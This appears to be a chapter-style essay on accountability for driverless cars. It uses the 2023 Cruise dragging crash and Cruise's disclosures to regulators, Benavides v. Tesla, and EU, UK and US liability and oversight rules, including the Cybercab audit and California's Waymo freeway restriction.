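The crash of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what recordings can and can't establish. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering firm Exponent into the car and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company told regulators. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines into one sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

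At about 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green, and a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | she crosses the taxi's lane while it accelerates from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | she stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
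| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | she lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it |
| −0.25 | the taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | the taxi stops |
| 1.83 | it starts moving again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | uneven wheel rotation makes the software stop the car |
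| 8.8 | the taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police concluded that this driver was "most at fault", and cited the pedestrian too.

#### Whether the taxi could have stopped

Exponent wrote that the taxi might have been unable to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's own analysis and says that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane would have prevented any contact.

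A rough calculation suggests this was only just possible. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 4.8 metres to stop. That would have left 1.7 metres, or 0.2 seconds, for the software and brakes to respond, and the software alone took about half a second.

Braking when the Nissan hit her would have been far easier, because the taxi was then about 23 metres from the point of impact and needed less than 5 metres to stop. Exponent's doubt is therefore hard to understand. Outsiders can't fully check its analysis because Cruise published only a redacted version.

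Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't consider collisions between other road users. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called tracking the pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". That may be right, but a car can slow down after a crash in the next lane without tracking the pedestrian precisely.

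He also criticises the taxi for accelerating towards her while she was in the crosswalk, which may have broken a Californian rule that drivers must slow down. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and she left the lane more than five seconds before the taxi arrived. But accelerating left a smaller safety margin if anything went wrong afterwards.

#### Why it moved again

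The car dragged the pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision, not because it ran short of time. Just before impact, the car's body hid most of her from the laser scanners, which could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal collision.

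The taxi was already in the outermost lane. It moved anyway because the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

According to Exponent's account of the rules, correcting either mistake would probably have kept the car still. Exponent calls the wrong collision type the "root cause" and the map error a "contributing factor", but that ranking is partly a matter of judgement. The ranking matters for accountability because different people may have labelled the map and designed the collision detector. The software had also stopped recognising the pedestrian reliably, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so identifying the pedestrian correctly would not have changed its response.

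Remote staff had no chance to intervene, because the taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second and was already moving again when they connected to it. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and a 45-second video from nine cameras showed the whole sequence. The video had been ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, after it had processed the rest of the car's data.

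The company's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first collision. During the night, chief executive Kyle Vogt cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. The head of government affairs suggested showing it to regulators first to "establish clear fault of human driver". Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone did. But journalists saw a video that ended just before the taxi hit her, and Cruise didn't correct that account once it had the full recording.

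On 3 October, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other agencies. Its staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise employees say the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments, and that they discussed the dragging with those officials. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours. The DMV says it learned about the dragging from another agency.

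A forensic search could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Quinn Emanuel also could not tell which employees had opened the photographs, because the database didn't record that. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation also failed to establish exactly what the remote staff had seen. One had apparently described the pedestrian landing on the bonnet, and another had seen the car pulling over. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned who they were, Cruise had laid off much of its workforce, and neither gave an interview. Investigators could date the taxi's movements to a hundredth of a second, but they had to rely on people's memories to work out what those people had known.

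Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, none of them regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) points out that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'.

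In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and California's utilities regulator $112,500 for withholding information.

All three payments were for what Cruise had disclosed, not for how its car had driven. They totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits did the company much more harm. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped them nationwide, recalled 950 cars and later cut 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

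### Whether learning leaves nobody responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, and that they can't control it unless they can predict its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour comes from experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict it. Blaming either of them for harm it causes would therefore be unjust, and society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

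The argument works best for machines that keep learning during use. The driving, medical and fusion policies described earlier mostly have fixed weights, and a company decides when to change them and how to test the result. The argument also requires too much foresight before anyone can be held responsible. Cruise's engineers couldn't have predicted this exact sequence of events, but they could have predicted that a person might end up under a car after a collision. They chose a design that let the car drive on without anyone checking. That choice had nothing to do with learning, and Cruise was answerable for it.

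Still, Matthias was right about part of the problem. Dozens of people may each make a small, reasonable decision about a system that kills someone, and perhaps none of them deserves much blame. A careful company may also have a system fail in a way that no known test would have revealed. A law can still hold the company responsible without blaming it, by making it pay for the injury on the ground that it profits from the machine and can insure against the loss.

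The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that the wrong person gets blamed. She calls the human closest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Prosecutors charged Uber's test operator but not Uber, which fits this pattern.

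Elish's claim can hold even when the human was at fault. A careless person should still answer only for what they had the time, information and authority to prevent, and the company sets most of those conditions. A court doesn't have to blame only one party.

### A jury divides the fault

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility in this way in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

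Tesla blames McGee's recklessness and denies that a defect in the car caused the crash. The plaintiffs argue that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe it was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A driver's recklessness and a company's misleading claims can both contribute to a crash, since a driver can be reckless partly because the company has encouraged him to trust its system too much.

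On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, so the jury valued the full loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

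In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the appeal, as does the Washington Legal Foundation, which argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible (Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)).

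The attorneys general of the three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026). If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million and would cut the punitive damages by $72 million. If it multiplies the full compensatory damages, the limit would have no effect because it would be $387 million, more than the punitive damages awarded.

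Tesla urged the 11th Circuit in a filing to vacate the $243 million verdict over a fatal crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November 2026). The appeal is still pending.

The case has limited relevance to driverless taxis. McGee had to supervise Autopilot, and the jury assigned most of the fault to others rather than Tesla. A taxi passenger has no such duty, so the company has no driver to share the blame with. But the verdict shows that a jury can hold a company partly responsible for how a driver using its system behaved, even when the driver was plainly careless.

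### Claims and record-keeping in the European Union

Injured people in Europe have often found it harder than Americans to get a company's internal records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive should reduce that disadvantage for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It also explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free open-source software developed outside any business.

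Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by their later updates or by their failure to supply a necessary security update. This matters for learned systems because a car or an insulin pump that was safe when its owner bought it can suddenly become dangerous.

Suppose a pump gives its wearer too much insulin. She doesn't have the logs and couldn't interpret the network's weights if she had them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what is relevant, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the pump was defective if

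- the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence,
- she shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that the case is still excessively difficult to prove, the court will presume a defect, or its link to the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions, which gives them a strong reason to keep good logs.

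Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. This is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's gap, but the defence is narrow because it depends on what anyone could have known rather than what the company knew. Courts can use the directive to make a manufacturer hand over evidence and pay compensation, but not to take a dangerous product off the road.

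The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anyone. Systems it classes as high-risk must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Designers must also make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

These duties are sensible, but nobody can press a stop button in time to prevent a decision that takes 50 microseconds. The Act requires oversight to suit the risk and the context, which leaves a lot open to interpretation.

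The EU has also postponed the duties through an amendment described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Cars are mostly excluded because they need approval under separate EU rules before they go on sale. Future versions of those rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account. Purely military systems are exempt. Once the duties apply, authorities can demand documents, impose fines and take a system off the market, but the Act gives victims no compensation.

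### A company in place of the driver in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with the lack of a human driver. It requires every authorised self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. If the car speeds while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for it, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody is in the driver's seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

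Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, but harder to measure. Regulators can demand information, impose fines, order a company to correct a problem and suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false or misleading safety information, can be a crime, and senior managers can also be liable. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame.

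Under an earlier law from 2018, the car's insurer pays an injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. But an insurer may refuse or reduce payment to its own customer if that customer skipped an update they knew was safety-critical.

On paper, this is the clearest of the three arrangements, because the responsible company is known before anything goes wrong. But most of it depends on detailed regulations, which the government aimed to complete in the second half of 2027, and no court has yet applied it to a serious crash.

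### Self-certification in the United States

According to NHTSA, American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the agency investigates afterwards if it has doubts. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but none specifies how well software must drive.

Tesla tested this arrangement on 3 September 2026, when it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the car met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day to examine the technical basis for that claim and whether Tesla had decided that some standards didn't apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency estimated that the query covered 1,000 cars, while Texas had registered 45, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers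 federal safety probe*.

Tesla's claim looks weakest on the brake standard, which requires a driver to operate the main brakes by foot. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls for certification and then removed them.

Amazon's Zoox tried the same approach in 2022. After about two years of dispute with NHTSA, it gave up and sought an exemption (Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026)). Zoox got permission for commercial rides in summer 2026, but the law caps it at 2,500 vehicles a year. It also had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance. Self-certification has no such cap, so Tesla will gain a large advantage if NHTSA accepts its reasoning.

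NHTSA can compel answers. It sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 questions. *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, reports that the penalty for not answering is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million. A single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach that maximum. If Tesla answered none of the questions and each counted as a separate violation, reaching it would take about eight months.

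Tesla responded by the 30 October deadline but asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public file contains nothing of substance about certification. The only public technical document is a 30-page guide for emergency workers. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the rest stays confidential. The agency has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

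The audit concerns the Cybercab's equipment, so even a complete answer would not show whether the car drives safely. NHTSA is rewriting eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, so later cars may not face the same legal problem.

NHTSA's authority over defects applies more directly to driving software. If a car's behaviour poses an unreasonable risk, the agency can press the manufacturer to recall it. After a formal finding, it can order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court. NHTSA can then open a recall query to examine whether the repair worked, as it did in the case of Waymo and the school buses about a year after Waymo had finished the repair. It can demand data and push for a better repair, but it doesn't test or approve the new software before the company installs it.

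### States that can restrict a fleet

States decide whether a driverless service may operate on their roads, so they can act faster. Texas has required authorisation since 28 May 2026. An operator must declare that its cars comply with federal rules, carry insurance and a recording device, and can bring themselves to a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the cars endanger the public (Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*). The Cruise taxi was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian, so having this function does not guarantee that it works safely.

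In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could do nothing except contact the company, because state law allowed tickets only for the person driving (Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025)). Arizona and Texas already let officers cite the registered owner.

A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police report a driverless car's "noncompliance" to the DMV. The original bill would have allowed tickets. Peter Finn, a leader of the Teamsters union, compared the weaker version to a courtesy note. But a reliable list of violations could matter more to a company with thousands of cars than fines of a few hundred dollars, which would hardly affect it, if the DMV uses the list to decide which companies keep their permits.

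The department can now also act more precisely. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to scale back its operations. Two months later, after the dragging, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it impose targeted restrictions on a fleet and let police cite companies, according to *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a report reposted by Freedom Bunker.

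The DMV used this power on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways over the work-zone incidents described earlier. The order covers passenger service and driverless testing and has no end date. Waymo can still operate on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. If the DMV could only have suspended the entire service, it might have hesitated longer, because many of Waymo's passengers would have gone back to riding in cars driven by people.

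The order places the burden of proof on Waymo, whereas under a federal recall the company could install the repair first and wait for NHTSA to question it. But the DMV will depend heavily on data that Waymo supplies, and the restriction doesn't compensate anyone a car has injured. The department's authority also doesn't extend beyond California, as Potter (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's pause on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin is voluntary, so California's order doesn't prevent the company from resuming there at any time.
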